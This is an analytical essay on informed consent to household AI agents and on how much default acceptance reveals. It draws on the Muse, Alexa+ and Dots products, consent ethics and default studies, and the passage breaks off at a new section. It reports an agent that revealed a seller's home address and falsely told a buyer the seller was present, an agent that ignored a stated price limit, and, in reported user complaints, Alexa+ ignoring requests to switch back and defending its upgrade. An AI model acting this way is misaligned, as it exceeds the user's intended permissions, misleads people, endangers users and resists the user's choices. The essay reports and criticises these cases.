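# Informed consent to AI agents in the home and the problem of default acceptance

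## What consent has to establish when an AI agent enters a home

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools and accounts to take actions, often over many steps without a new instruction for each. Companies now sell agents for household use in speakers, phone apps and shopping accounts, and most people give them access by leaving a setting unchanged or pressing "allow". Either act gives the agent authorization, meaning permission for its access or actions. Informed consent also requires that the agreement be voluntary, specific, based on understanding, and open to withdrawal. A household can authorize an agent without anyone in it having given informed consent, and how much that matters depends on what the agent can access.

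### What a household agent can reach

Smart-home devices used to wait for a command. *Advancing Responsible Innovation in Agentic AI* (Chandra and Navneet, 2025) describes a shift to proactive systems, which act on what they have inferred about a household's routines. Alexa+, the language-model version of Amazon's voice assistant, is in between. It answers requests, but it can also order takeout, book a ride, schedule a home repair and, when paired with Ring cameras, alert the household to unusual patterns. Amazon made it free to Prime subscribers in February, after tens of millions of people had joined the trial (Amazon, 2026). By late October, Amazon put the number of customers using "the new Alexa experiences" at hundreds of millions (Amazon, 2026). That figure is hard to convert into a count of homes because it may include people who have used only Alexa for Shopping, an assistant for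 Amazon's store that had more than 400 million users in a year (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse*).

OpenAI's Dots go further towards acting unprompted. They are assistants inside ChatGPT that can browse the web, send email and buy things, depending on which accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month and opened them to the $20 plan on December 2, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Meta's Muse is a similar and popular rival. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that Dots will "find ways to help before you ask". In one example, a Dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

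Products like these rely on four kinds of access, of which sensing is the most familiar. Amazon now sells a version of its Echo Studio speaker with a camera, which lets the owner look in on the room while away. Bee, an Amazon wearable, turns the wearer's conversations into summaries and to-do lists and can connect to Alexa+, though Amazon (2026) says it deletes the audio after processing. Simpler devices also sense activity in the home. In Chandra and Navneet's comparison of home products, a water monitor exposes a family's habits and smart lighting shows whether anyone is home.

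Access to records includes messages, calendars, purchases and saved passwords. Customers can email a school schedule to Alexa+ and find it on the family calendar, and Dots can sign in to websites with credentials from a password manager (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). Physical control covers locks, lights and heating, which the newest $99.99 Echo Dot can connect to out of the box. The remaining kind is acting in the user's name by buying, booking or replying, which creates expectations among people outside the home and sometimes debts to them. These kinds easily overlap. For example, when a user holds a cereal box up to the Echo Studio's camera, Alexa can help reorder it, so access to the camera can lead to a purchase.

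### Where the conditions of consent come from

The standard for valid consent comes from medicine. US courts first recognized a need for patients' consent to treatment in 1914, in *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital*. They did not require physicians to give patients the relevant information until 1957, in *Salgo v. Leland Stanford*, according to an Encyclopedia.com entry, *Informed Consent*. Research ethics developed a similar standard in response to abuse. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments, made voluntary consent essential. The founding statement in the United States is *The Belmont Report*, published in 1979 and now kept by the Department of Health and Human Services. It cites the Tuskegee study, which left poor Black men with syphilis untreated, and divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness.

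Voluntary consent must be free of coercion and undue influence. The HHS report's examples of undue influence include manipulating someone's choice through the controlling influence of a close relative, which is not an unusual situation in a household. The report also makes investigators responsible for checking whether the subject has understood. It says this duty grows with the risk and suggests an oral or written test where suitable.

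In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent is specific because one person agrees to another's doing something under a certain description. A man who agrees to an examination for testicular cancer has agreed to be touched only as part of that examination. Consent is also revocable, so he can change his mind, and research subjects may withdraw at any time. The entry also lists capacity as a requirement, meaning the ability to make the decision at all, which children and some adults lack.

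If consent required understanding everything, almost nobody could consent to surgery, let alone to a language model. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that the duty to disclose exists mainly to prevent illegitimate control over someone's decision, a form of fraud, and that consent can therefore be valid even when the person has not understood everything that ought to be disclosed. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* holds that the person must still understand what she is authorizing. This seems a reasonable and fairly lenient standard for the home. People don't need to know how Alexa+ works, but if it can spend money, they need to know that it can.

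Not every permission calls for the same care. When a nurse shows a patient the needle and the patient holds out an arm, few would insist on an explanation of the risks of a blood draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a sliding scale, on which the need for robust consent rises with the risk of the intervention, how private the matters it touches are, and the extent to which the practitioner has conflicts of interest and works unsupervised. A thermostat schedule sits low on that scale, and a door lock sits much higher. A shopping agent supplied by a shop also raises the need for robust consent, because it has a conflict of interest.

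### What a "yes" changes

Many philosophers, borrowing a phrase from Heidi Hurd, say that consent works a moral "magic" by making permissible an act that would otherwise have wronged someone. For example, a stranger wrongs a family by watching their living room through a camera, but a security firm they hired to watch it does not, even if both see the same pictures.

Medical law can treat a lack of informed consent as battery or as negligence. Under battery, touching a patient without consent is a wrong in itself, while under negligence the patient has to prove that the physician breached a duty and that the breach caused damage. According to Encyclopedia.com's entry on research with human subjects, also titled *Informed Consent*, consent fails under either doctrine if the physician withheld information that might have been material to the decision. The contrast between battery and negligence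 applies fairly well to homes, at least as a guide to what people object to. Someone who does not want a microphone in the bedroom usually objects to being listened to, whether or not any loss follows, while someone whose agent ordered the wrong sofa objects to the mistaken purchase.

### Data and decisions

Consent to data collection covers a definite flow of information, which a firm can describe in advance: what the microphone picks up, where the recording goes, and how long the firm keeps it. People may still not read the description, as experience with cookie banners suggests.

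A user who authorizes an agent to act hands over decisions that nobody has made yet. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, gives the example of a standing assignment to watch an internet bill, flag a price rise and look for a better deal. Neither the user nor OpenAI knows at setup which supplier the agent will find or what conditions will come with the offer. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which proposes an authorization framework for agents, treats it as infeasible to list every allowed operation in advance. One instruction can also set off a long chain of sub-actions, and Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of thirty experts, warn that attribution gets harder with each one.

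People can disagree about what an instruction permits an agent to do. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) had three computer-science students label 156 short scenarios, each pairing an instruction with a proposed action involving files, calendars, messages or purchases. The students chose between acting, asking permission, asking for a missing fact and refusing, and they agreed unanimously on 79 scenarios, about half. In twelve matched pairs, Pochampally changed only whether the user had asked for the action or for something narrower, such as reviewing a calendar for conflicts when the proposed action was to move a meeting. Votes to proceed fell from 80.6% to 52.8%, so slightly more than half still favored an action the user had not requested. Three students are a small panel and do not represent householders. Still, if careful readers disagree this much about what a written instruction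 permits, a one-word "allow" cannot settle it either.

AI agents do not reliably ask the user when their permissions are unclear. All ten models that Pochampally tested stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task with tools than when judging a proposed action, and one model's rate dropped from 47.5% to 4.2%. The OpenAI models in the test are from an older generation than those now behind Dots, so the rates may have changed. The tested models followed explicit rules almost perfectly, which suggests that vague permissions are more of a problem than disobedience.

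*Anumati* (2026) points out that under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a US model law, a contract formed by an electronic agent binds the person it acts for, even if that person is unaware of the contract. Withdrawing consent also works differently for agents than for recording. When a user revokes consent to recording, the recording stops, and the firm can often delete the data it holds. *Delegation Rights* (2026) sensibly calls for revocation to cancel an agent's credentials and halt its pending actions, but this cannot recall an email that a landlord has already read.

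Proactive help complicates consent further. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) raises the question of whether a user has implicitly consented when a robot infers what they want and acts unasked. It cites an experiment with 373 participants in which a robot's competence was the main driver of people's willingness to delegate to it. This suggests that people who say yes may be confident that the robot works well but have thought little about the limits of what it may do.

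I think users can consent to an AI agent without foreseeing its every action. People have always delegated decisions they could not foresee to plumbers, accountants and spouses, and we do not call those arrangements defective. Patients may ask a doctor to decide for them, and since 2018 US rules have let research participants authorize future studies on their donated blood without hearing about each one. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) describes organizations doing the same when they approve rules, such as "draft but do not send", and leave the individual acts to whoever works under them. But this kind of consent depends on the user knowing roughly where the rule stops. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that they cared whether an action matched what they had wanted and whether they could undo it, separately from whether the system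 allowed it.

### What a recorded "yes" can show

A default is the setting that applies if the person does nothing. Default acceptance occurs when a firm counts someone as having agreed because they left a default unchanged or took the preselected path. A standing permission, such as "always allow", covers all later actions of the same kind. Meta's Muse disclosed a home address under such a permission. With per-action approval, a prompt lets the user allow or deny each action before it happens. Products mix these forms. For example, a Dot can monitor the internet bill under a standing assignment, while US subscribers approve its purchases through ChatGPT Wallet.

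Of these, default acceptance is the hardest to interpret, because silence can mean more than one thing. A patient who watches a nurse approach with a syringe and does not protest has agreed, by a convention they both know. Where no such convention exists, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, "presumed consent" is better understood as a claim that the person would have agreed. Evidence can bear on that claim, so the empirical question for household agents is how well a recorded "yes" reflects what the person understood and wanted.

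Suppose that half of a product's users would want a feature if they understood it. If 95% of those users leave it switched on, and so do 90% of the users who would not want it, then about 51% of the people recorded as saying "yes" would want the feature (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90)). That is barely more than the 50% of all users who would want it, so the firm has learned almost nothing from the record. If a screen with no preselected answer instead drew a "yes" from 80% of the users who would want the feature and 20% of those who would not, the share would be 80%. How much a "yes" shows about what users want depends largely on how often people who would not want the feature say "yes" anyway, and a high acceptance rate alone cannot show that.

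Researchers can test in other ways whether acceptance reflects informed consent. They can switch the default for a random half of users and measure how much acceptance changes. They can ask people to say what they have agreed to, as the HHS report proposes for risky research, or show them a log of what the agent did and ask whether any of it surprised them. Medicine shows the risk of skipping these checks. Polls of US physicians, summarized in Encyclopedia.com's entry *Informed Consent*, found that most understood informed consent to be a signed form or a disclosure.

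None of these measurements covers bystanders, the people affected by a household agent that someone else set up, such as children, partners, guests, cleaners and neighbors. There is often no record of bystanders consenting. One Prime membership brings Alexa+ to the whole household, and a friend who talks to someone wearing a Bee may end up in the device's summary.

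## Meta's Muse: one standing permission and a disclosed home address

Meta launched Muse in September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents it as a "secure, private personal AI agent" that helps people proactively. Meta promotes it for tasks such as answering messages on Facebook Marketplace, where people sell used goods, often to strangers who come to collect them. Within three weeks, Muse had sent one such buyer to a user's home without the user's knowledge.

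### The keyboard sale

In late September, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, listed a keyboard on Marketplace and entered his home address as the pickup location. He let Muse handle his listings for the day to see if it could spare him the haggling. He told Grantham-Philips (2026), in the Associated Press report *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, that he went into it "like a guinea pig". When he first gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile, he chose "always allow".

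Muse accepted a buyer's low offer, gave him Robb's address when he asked, and arranged a pickup. *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) describes a screenshot in which Muse told Robb what happened next. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 in the evening and messaged several times. At 9:27 Robb's account automatically replied "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then sent him an apology from Robb's account and offered to try again another day. These times come from Muse's message, and a language model's account of its own conduct is weaker evidence than a server log.

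Robb says Muse did not ask him about the sale until the buyer had turned up. David Singleton, of the Muse team, wrote on X that he had contacted Robb to investigate. He added that when Meta had looked into similar reports, it had "consistently learned that Muse was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". Meta also says Muse checks with users before sensitive actions.

Robb later learned that the disclosure happened because of the "always allow" permission. He had thought that Muse would check with him before sharing his address or accepting an offer, whichever option he had chosen. This partly reconciles the two accounts. Muse may well have asked for permission only once, at setup, and then treated the answer as covering everything that followed.

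### What "always allow" allowed

Robb gave permission for a service, but the harm came from a stored address, a negotiation and a message, each fairly ordinary. Facebook already had the address, the negotiation could cost Robb a few dollars at most, and sellers often tell buyers "I'm here". Together they brought a stranger to his building at night, expecting him to come down. Writing for the security company Malwarebytes, Arntz (2026) warns in *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home* that an agent may treat permission to reply as permission to share sensitive information or commit the user to a meeting.

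Listing all such combinations on the permission screen would probably have been hard for Meta, because their number grows quickly. An agent with four separate abilities or stores of data can combine two or more of them in 11 ways. With eight, there are 247 combinations, and each further addition slightly more than doubles the total. These counts are only a rough guide to the risk, because most combinations will never hurt anyone, and the order of the steps and the identity of the recipient also matter.

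A bigger obstacle is that the same combination can be helpful or harmful. Buyers need the pickup address to know where to come. If Robb had been at home and happy with the price, the same steps would have sold his keyboard. They went wrong because he was out that evening and had not yet heard some details of the deal, and neither fact existed when he pressed the button. So a list of actions poorly describes what an agent will do, even if the user reads all of it. Jenkins and colleagues argue that oversight has to cover the whole trajectory of an agent's actions, decisions and disclosures as circumstances change.

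More access usually widens this gap between permission and action, though it can also prevent mistakes. If Robb had connected his calendar, Muse might have seen that he was out and proposed another time, but it could also have told the buyer exactly when the apartment would be empty. Veronica Rivera, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, compares using an agent to handing someone "your keys and a to-do list", and says that both the help and the risk depend on what the user gives it access to.

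A rule about the outcome, such as "Don't give anyone my address until I say so", would have covered this sale and others without the need for a list. Robb gave Muse a similar rule afterwards, telling it never to agree to a pickup without checking first. Per-action approval would also have caught the problem, but would have required Robb to read every reply before it went out.

Such rules help only if the agent follows them. On another item, Muse appears to have suggested that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, and Meta acknowledged the error to the Associated Press. A product on the market can evidently do worse at following such rules than the models in Pochampally's test.

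### Messages on a columnist's Mac

Robb and Meta agree that he gave Muse access to Marketplace, but in a second case Meta and the user disagree about whether he gave permission at all. Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, reported that Muse watched notifications on his Mac, including those from Messages, though he had not given it that specific access. Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone replied that the integration is "entirely opt-in" and that a user has to turn on both a Messages connector in Muse and Full Disk Access, a Mac setting that opens most of the computer's private data to an app. Aten says he turned on neither.

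Grantham-Philips's report of the exchange doesn't establish how Muse got the text. Aten complained about notifications and Stone answered about the connector, so both could be right if Muse saw messages in notifications without using the connector. A record of which permissions were on, and when, would help settle the question.

Unless Aten misread what Muse showed him, he had not given informed consent, whether or not he turned on both settings. If his account is right, Muse had no authorization to read his messages. If he did turn on both settings, he didn't realize, or at least didn't remember, what they allowed. The friends who wrote to him had not given informed consent either.

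### Apple's new controls

On October 2, soon after Aten's report, Apple announced that it would tighten Full Disk Access. The setting exists mainly to let backup software copy everything, and Bloomberg's *Apple to Tighten Mac Data Controls in Guard Against AI Agents* (2026) lists system files, mail, messages and browsing history among the data it makes accessible. Apple said that some developers, which it did not name, were using the setting in ways that could expose such data without users fully understanding the implications. In future, granting access would require "very explicit user action". *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (Pogorelec, 2026) notes that Apple gave no date and did not explain how the controls would work. Apple said it wanted people to understand the risks and "make informed decisions", which is close to the language of medical consent.

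The details came on November 16, in a test version of macOS 27.3. When a user adds an app, the default button is now "Choose Folders", which limits the app to what the user picks (Tsai, *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, 2026). To grant full access, the user has to click "Bypass System Protections", press a separate red button for each type of data, turn the access on, and enter a password. A red stop sign then stays beside the app in the settings. Apple also split a related permission, for controlling the Mac and reading data from it, into two clearer options (MacRumors, *macOS 27.3 Warns Against Giving AI Apps Full Mac Control*, 2026).

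Tsai objected that apps could not specify which folders they needed, so users would have to find the right settings themselves and go through even more steps than before. Apple seems to have responded to at least part of this complaint. Pandey (2026), in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*, reports that a later test version adds Private Folders, which lets an app request particular sensitive folders.

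These changes are sensible and should make disputes like Aten's rarer, because a person who has pressed a labeled red button for each kind of data has at least had a chance to notice what they are sharing. But permissions users granted earlier stay in effect, so someone who gave an agent Full Disk Access in September will see none of the new prompts unless they grant it again. The controls would not have helped Robb either, because his address was already in his Marketplace profile and Muse runs on a cloud computer. Apple can limit which files an app reads on a Mac, but it has little control over what an agent does with an address.

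### Taking permission back

Robb largely disconnected Muse from his apps after the incident. That stopped it from making further deals for him, but the buyer still knew where he lived. A leaked home address is harder to change than a leaked password because changing it means moving.

Revocation has a similar limit inside the agent's own systems. Ebrahim Bagheri, who studies information at the University of Toronto, gives the example of an agent with access to a credit card. The agent can read the whole transaction history in under a second, and although the user can withdraw access later, there is "no taking back" what it has already seen. The user can replace the card, but the history still shows where they shop and may also show what they earn or which clinic they visit.

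Deletion is a separate step from revocation, and it depends on the firm. Users of OpenAI's Dots can turn off memory sharing between Dots and ChatGPT, but this does not automatically delete what the agent has already received. OpenAI lets users request deletion, though their rights vary by where they live. Meta lets Muse users delete their message history and some other information. These tools are useful, but users who believe that disconnecting an agent also deletes their data will not look for them.

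Other recipients are even harder to reach. Jenkins and colleagues point out that one agent may combine a base model, plugins, stored memories and sub-agents, and that different parties may build or operate these parts. If an agent has passed an address to a sub-agent run by another company, cutting off the first agent does not by itself erase the sub-agent's copy. Some recipients are people, since contractors quietly placed some of the phone calls that users asked Muse to make, according to internal posts seen by Reuters and reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports*. A user who asked Muse to call a plumber may therefore have given their address to a contractor too, without knowing there was a contractor to ask to delete it.

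Revoking an agent's permission can't take back what the user has already disclosed, just as nobody can take back a secret told to a friend. But a single press of "allow" can disclose years of records before the user has seen the agent do anything useful, which leaves little chance to start small and stop early. The option to revoke therefore makes the first permission seem less important than it is.

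### Failed consent or a faulty product

There is a good case that Robb consented. He reviews technology for a living and knew he was experimenting. He put his address in a field meant for buyers and pressed a button whose label included the word "always". He also wanted what Muse offered. Kinchlow (2026), who has sold everything from cars to Pokémon cards on Marketplace, writes in *Meta AI Shares Seller's Address* that buyers can turn a simple sale into a part-time job, and that an agent to answer them and negotiate within limits sounds "genuinely useful". If the agent asked about every reply, the seller would still have to do much of that work.

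The incident did not put Robb off agents. He expects them to improve, would consider turning Muse back on, and has since been testing a rival, Grok Bot. Many others have chosen to use agents too. *Meta expands Muse to the U.K* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that people downloaded Muse 3 million times in its first week and that Meta launched it in the UK on November 24. It would be condescending to treat all of these people as if a button had misled them.

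Still, a person can want the service and misunderstand the permission. Robb's interest in a better version of Muse is evidence of what he wants next, but it doesn't mean he had agreed to the visit. His is also a single case, and he took up the agent partly to review it and lives in a building with security. He said it could have been far worse if a stranger had turned up at the home of someone more vulnerable.

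Whether consent failed depends on which of Muse's actions is considered. By Robb's own later account, his permission covered giving out the address, so Muse had authorization, but he believed it would ask first. His consent falls short of even Bromwich and Millum's lenient standard, because he did not understand that he was authorizing Muse to give his address to a stranger without asking him. His mistake was reasonable, since Meta says that Muse checks before sensitive actions, and the seller's home address is among the most sensitive details in the sale of a keyboard.

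"Yep I'm here!" was a product error. Robb had agreed to automatic replies, but that agreement can't plausibly be read to include telling a buyer something false about where he was. The $100 mistake was also a product error, because Muse didn't keep to a limit Robb had stated. Montana's attorney general is leading a multi-state investigation into a more serious allegation, that Muse exposed data such as other people's bank balances, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). If true, that would be a product error too, because no permission from one user could make it acceptable to show them a stranger's finances.

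The two failures need different fixes. If the setup process had plainly stated that Muse could give Robb's address to buyers without asking, he might well have chosen another setting or a public meeting place. That statement would not have stopped the false reply, which Meta could have prevented by having Muse confirm that he was home. A prompt notification might have prevented both failures. Jenkins and colleagues say that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, the authority to do so, procedures to follow, and enough information to understand the situation. Robb had the authority to call off the sale and could have done so with one message, but he did not hear about the deal until the buyer was at the building.

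## Amazon's Alexa: what leaving a default unchanged says about consent

Robb at least pressed a button before Muse gave out his address. Amazon has changed many of its Echo speakers without their owners pressing anything. In March 2025 it withdrew a privacy setting, and around the turn of 2026 it began moving Prime members to Alexa+ without asking them first. Amazon defended the withdrawal by saying that few people used the setting, and it promotes Alexa+ by citing how much people use it. In both cases Amazon infers what people want from what they did about a default, which is harder than it seems.

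### A privacy setting with few users

The "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" setting let an Echo process spoken requests itself instead of sending the audio to Amazon's cloud. Owners had to find the setting and turn it on. On March 14, 2025, Amazon emailed the people who had turned it on that the option would end on March 28, according to Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon*. Amazon explained in the email that Alexa's new generative AI features "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". It also said that it was focusing on the privacy tools customers used most and that fewer than 0.03% of customers used this one, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*.

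The engineering argument is reasonable, since a large language model needs far more computing power than a cheap speaker has, and maintaining a separate local system for very few people costs money. But Amazon also withdrew the option from owners who had no interest in Alexa+. Their speakers could already handle the older Alexa's requests at home. Consumer Action Taskforce's *Amazon Echo changes terms of voice usage* (2025) infers from archived help pages that this had been possible since about 2022. The new features explain why Amazon would prefer to run everything in the cloud, but these owners gained nothing from the change.

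The 0.03% figure depends heavily on whom Amazon counted. Only three models could process the audio themselves, and only for US customers who had set their devices to English. According to Amazon's help page, quoted in *Alexa Removing “Do Not Send Voice Recordings” Feature*, several other Echo models could use the setting if one of those three was on the same home network. SecurityWeek gives the figure as a share of customers, and KIRO 7's *Amazon drops ‘Do Not Send Voice Recordings’ setting with AI upgrade* gives it as a share of Echo users, but neither gives it as a share of the people who could have turned the setting on. If one customer in ten could have done so, up to 0.3% of those customers used it, and if one in a hundred could have, up to 3% did. Users of the setting were probably a small minority on any count.

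Some owners who could have used the setting didn't know about it. Tsai, the critic of Apple's new Mac controls, wrote that he had been unaware of it even though his own Echo Dot supported it. Turning the setting on also disabled features such as live translation. Suppose that 20% of customers would rather keep their voices out of the cloud, that 5% of those own suitable devices, that 5% of those have heard of the setting, and that 60% of those accept the lost features. Then 0.03% of all customers would turn it on (0.2 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.6). I made these numbers up, but they show that Amazon's figure is compatible with many customers wanting to keep their voices out of the cloud.

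Amazon automatically switched the remaining users to "Don't save recordings". This setting protects them less, because the audio still goes to Amazon, which says it deletes the recording after processing it. The two options are easy to confuse. KIRO 7 said the withdrawn option stopped Amazon from storing recordings, which is closer to what the surviving option does. "Don't save recordings" also turns off Voice ID, which recognizes individual speakers, so users lose personalized reminders and shopping. They also have to trust Amazon to delete the recordings, and in 2023 it paid $25 million to settle allegations that it had kept children's recordings for years.

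These users had made their wishes unusually clear to Amazon by finding an obscure setting and giving up features to use it. Although Amazon gave them two weeks' notice and the nearest remaining option, anyone who ignored the email ended up with the cloud processing they had specifically refused. Those who read it could accept the change or stop talking to a speaker they had already bought. Their continued use of Alexa is therefore poor evidence that they agreed.

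### Moving Prime members to Alexa+

Alexa+ started with people who asked to join an Early Access program. By December 30, 2025, Amazon had begun upgrading Prime members automatically, PiunikaWeb (2025) reported. Amazon told members by email that the upgrade "won't require any action from you", as quoted in Thurrott's *Amazon Starts Pushing Alexa+ to Prime Members with Echo Devices*. Members could not decline in advance, according to Android Authority's *Amazon is forcibly upgrading Prime members to Alexa Plus* (2026), but could return to the old Alexa by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+". The email went to Prime members, so other people in the home may have learned of the change only when the speaker answered in a new voice.

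Users could return to the original Alexa with one command per device, but it did not always work. Ticong (2026), in *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning*, describes Reddit users who said that Alexa+ ignored the command, and a handful who said that it responded by defending the upgrade. Another user reported a flood of advertisements after switching back. Some people had a practical reason to switch, because Alexa+ reportedly could not read Kindle books aloud, a feature some users rely on for accessibility. Others objected to how they had been upgraded, including a Reddit user quoted in TechRadar's *Amazon is pushing Alexa+ upgrades on Prime members*, who wrote, "It's all the non-consent that's bothering me right now." Complaints on Reddit can show that some people had these experiences, but not how common they were.

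Amazon presents the upgrade as a benefit of Prime membership that costs non-members $19.99 a month. It also has evidence that people like the product. In February Amazon (2026) said customers were interacting with Alexa+ more than twice as much as with the old assistant. By October the figure was two to three times.

But the upgrade also changed what the assistant could do. People had used the original Alexa mostly for single commands, such as playing music or checking the weather. Amazon promises that Alexa+ can arrange an oven repair with "no need to supervise or intervene". A customer who agreed years ago to a speaker that sets timers did not agree to an agent that books tradespeople. Whether leaving Alexa+ on amounts to agreement depends partly on how people treat defaults.

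### How much a default can move people

Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, asked 277 people who had taken an online health survey for permission to contact them about more surveys. When people had to tick a box to agree, 48.2% did, compared with 96.3% who agreed by leaving the box empty when ticking it meant refusing. Agreeing to further contact is a milder matter than agreeing to send household audio to a company.

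The two boxes differed in wording as well as in default, so the researchers ran an experiment with 235 more people from the same panel to separate the two effects. Each person saw a question with "yes" and "no" buttons, worded either as "Notify me" or as "Do NOT notify me". The researchers preselected the answer that allowed contact, the one that refused it, or neither. The table gives the percentage who agreed to be contacted.

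| Wording | No contact preselected | Nothing preselected | Contact preselected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Notify me" | 59.9% | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| "Do NOT notify me" | 44.2% | 70.8% | 76.9% |

Preselecting contact rather than no contact raised agreement by about 30 percentage points under both wordings. Neither education nor experience online made people noticeably less susceptible to the default. When nothing was preselected and people had to answer, they agreed almost as often as when contact was preselected, so preselecting "no contact" gave the more misleading picture of what this group would choose. However, everyone in the group had volunteered for surveys, and Johnson and colleagues caution that people might respond differently where privacy is at stake. A question with nothing preselected is not entirely neutral either, since the wording affected answers here and the order of the options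 affected choices in an MIT experiment on digital wallets.

The result may not be robust. *Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,920 Americans and found an effect of wording but no effect of the default. The same study repeated a classic experiment in which people imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to register as organ donors, and there the default did have an effect. Participants were recruited through Mechanical Turk, a site where people earn money for small online tasks, including surveys. Perhaps most of them already knew whether they wanted more surveys, and a default has less influence on people who have already decided.

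Defaults also matter when money is involved. New Jersey and Pennsylvania once offered drivers much the same choice between cheaper car insurance and a fuller right to sue after an accident, but with opposite defaults. About 20% of New Jersey drivers paid extra for the fuller right, while 75% of Pennsylvania drivers kept it, although giving it up would have saved them money. The states differ in other ways, but probably not enough to explain a gap that size.

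The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis of 58 studies with 73,675 participants, *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019). It found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In a choice between two options, that is roughly the difference between 63% of people choosing an option when it is the default and 37% choosing it when it is not. *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, in Behavioral Scientist, reports an average increase of 27%.

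That average is a poor guide to any single product, because the studies' results varied so much. White and colleagues (2021) note that chance could account for only about 2% of the variation, and that many studies found no effect or a negative one. In *The Limits of Defaults*, they report four experiments in which defaults had more influence when people decided quickly and little or none when they took longer. People who get an email about a free upgrade seem likely to decide quickly, or not to decide at all.

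The average effect reported for defaults may also be too high. Researchers disagree about how well nudges (changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open) work, and journals may publish successes more readily than failures. Chandrashekar and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison by DellaVigna and Linos, who found larger effects in published studies than in those reported by US "nudge units", teams that apply these methods to public policy. This suggests that selective reporting has inflated the published averages. But the comparison covered nudges in general, so it doesn't show how much to lower the estimate for defaults, and researchers reproduced the organ donation result in a large preregistered replication. For Alexa+, what matters is how many people who don't want it leave it on. None of these studies measured that, and a better estimate of the average wouldn't show it.

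### Why people stay

Jachimowicz and colleagues discuss three mechanisms behind the default effect: ease, implied endorsement and the reference point. They have quite different implications for consent.

Ease means that staying with the default takes no effort. Amazon's best argument that silence reflects users' views is that a short spoken command is enough to leave, so anyone who stays presumably doesn't mind Alexa+ very much. This holds for people who know the command and for whom it works. It doesn't apply to those who missed the email, and even for the others it shows only that they have no strong objection, not that they want an agent in their home.

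Implied endorsement means that people take the default as advice from whoever set it. Following advice can be a good way to decide, and Alexa+ may be good for its users. But people who keep it because they trust Amazon's judgment are relying on an adviser that profits from their decision. Amazon says that customers complete three times as many purchases with Alexa+ as with the original version, according to Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2026).

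People measure gains and losses from a state of affairs called the reference point, and they tend to feel losses more keenly. Before the upgrade, switching to Alexa+ might have meant losing a familiar voice and routines that worked. Afterwards, switching back means losing an assistant that can hold a conversation. The same person could reasonably prefer whichever version is already installed, in which case they had no settled preference for Amazon to discover. People's wishes about data are often divided anyway. Willis observes in *Why Not Privacy by Default?* that most consumers oppose tracking and also want many of the benefits it can provide.

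### What acceptance reveals

Suppose, for simplicity, that every customer either wants a feature or does not. Let *p* be the share who want it, and assume that all of them leave it on. Let *s* be the share of the unwilling who leave it on too, whether from inattention, trust or a command that failed. The probability that someone who left the feature on actually wants it is then

P(wants it | left on) = p / (p + s(1 − p))

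If 300 of 1,000 customers want the feature, *p* is 0.3. If *s* is 0.9, 630 of the 700 unwilling customers also leave it on. The company can truthfully report that 930 customers, or 93%, accepted. But only 300 of those 930, or 32%, want the feature, barely above the 30% among all customers.

The result changes a great deal with *s*, as the table shows for the same 30% who want the feature.

| Share of the unwilling who leave it on (*s*) | Acceptance rate | Share of accepters who want it |
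|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 30% |
| 90% | 93% | 32% |
| 50% | 65% | 46% |
| 20% | 44% | 68% |
| 10% | 37% | 81% |

The lower acceptance rates in this table are more informative. Most of the remaining users would be people who wanted the feature only if more than 57% of those who didn't want it switched it off. A company that sees only the 93% rate cannot tell whether most remaining users want the feature, because the rate would be the same if 93% of customers wanted it and everyone else turned it off.

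Informed consent also requires customers to understand the feature they want. If half of the 300 willing customers don't know that it can spend money, only 150 of the 930 who left it on, or 16%, both want it and know this basic fact.

Amazon could reply that people talk to Alexa much more than they used to. Use is better evidence of consent than inaction, but its strength depends on what people are using. After the upgrade, anyone who asks for the weather has to ask Alexa+ unless they have managed to switch back. People may talk more because they enjoy the conversation or because they have to repeat themselves. Some users complained that Alexa+ misunderstood basic commands. Many of the people counted in the February figure had also chosen to join Early Access, so they may differ from those Amazon moved automatically. A customer who regularly orders takeout through Alexa+ has shown fairly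 convincingly that she knows about that ability and wants it, but not that she wants Alexa+ to look for unusual patterns on her Ring cameras.

### Silence under the opposite default

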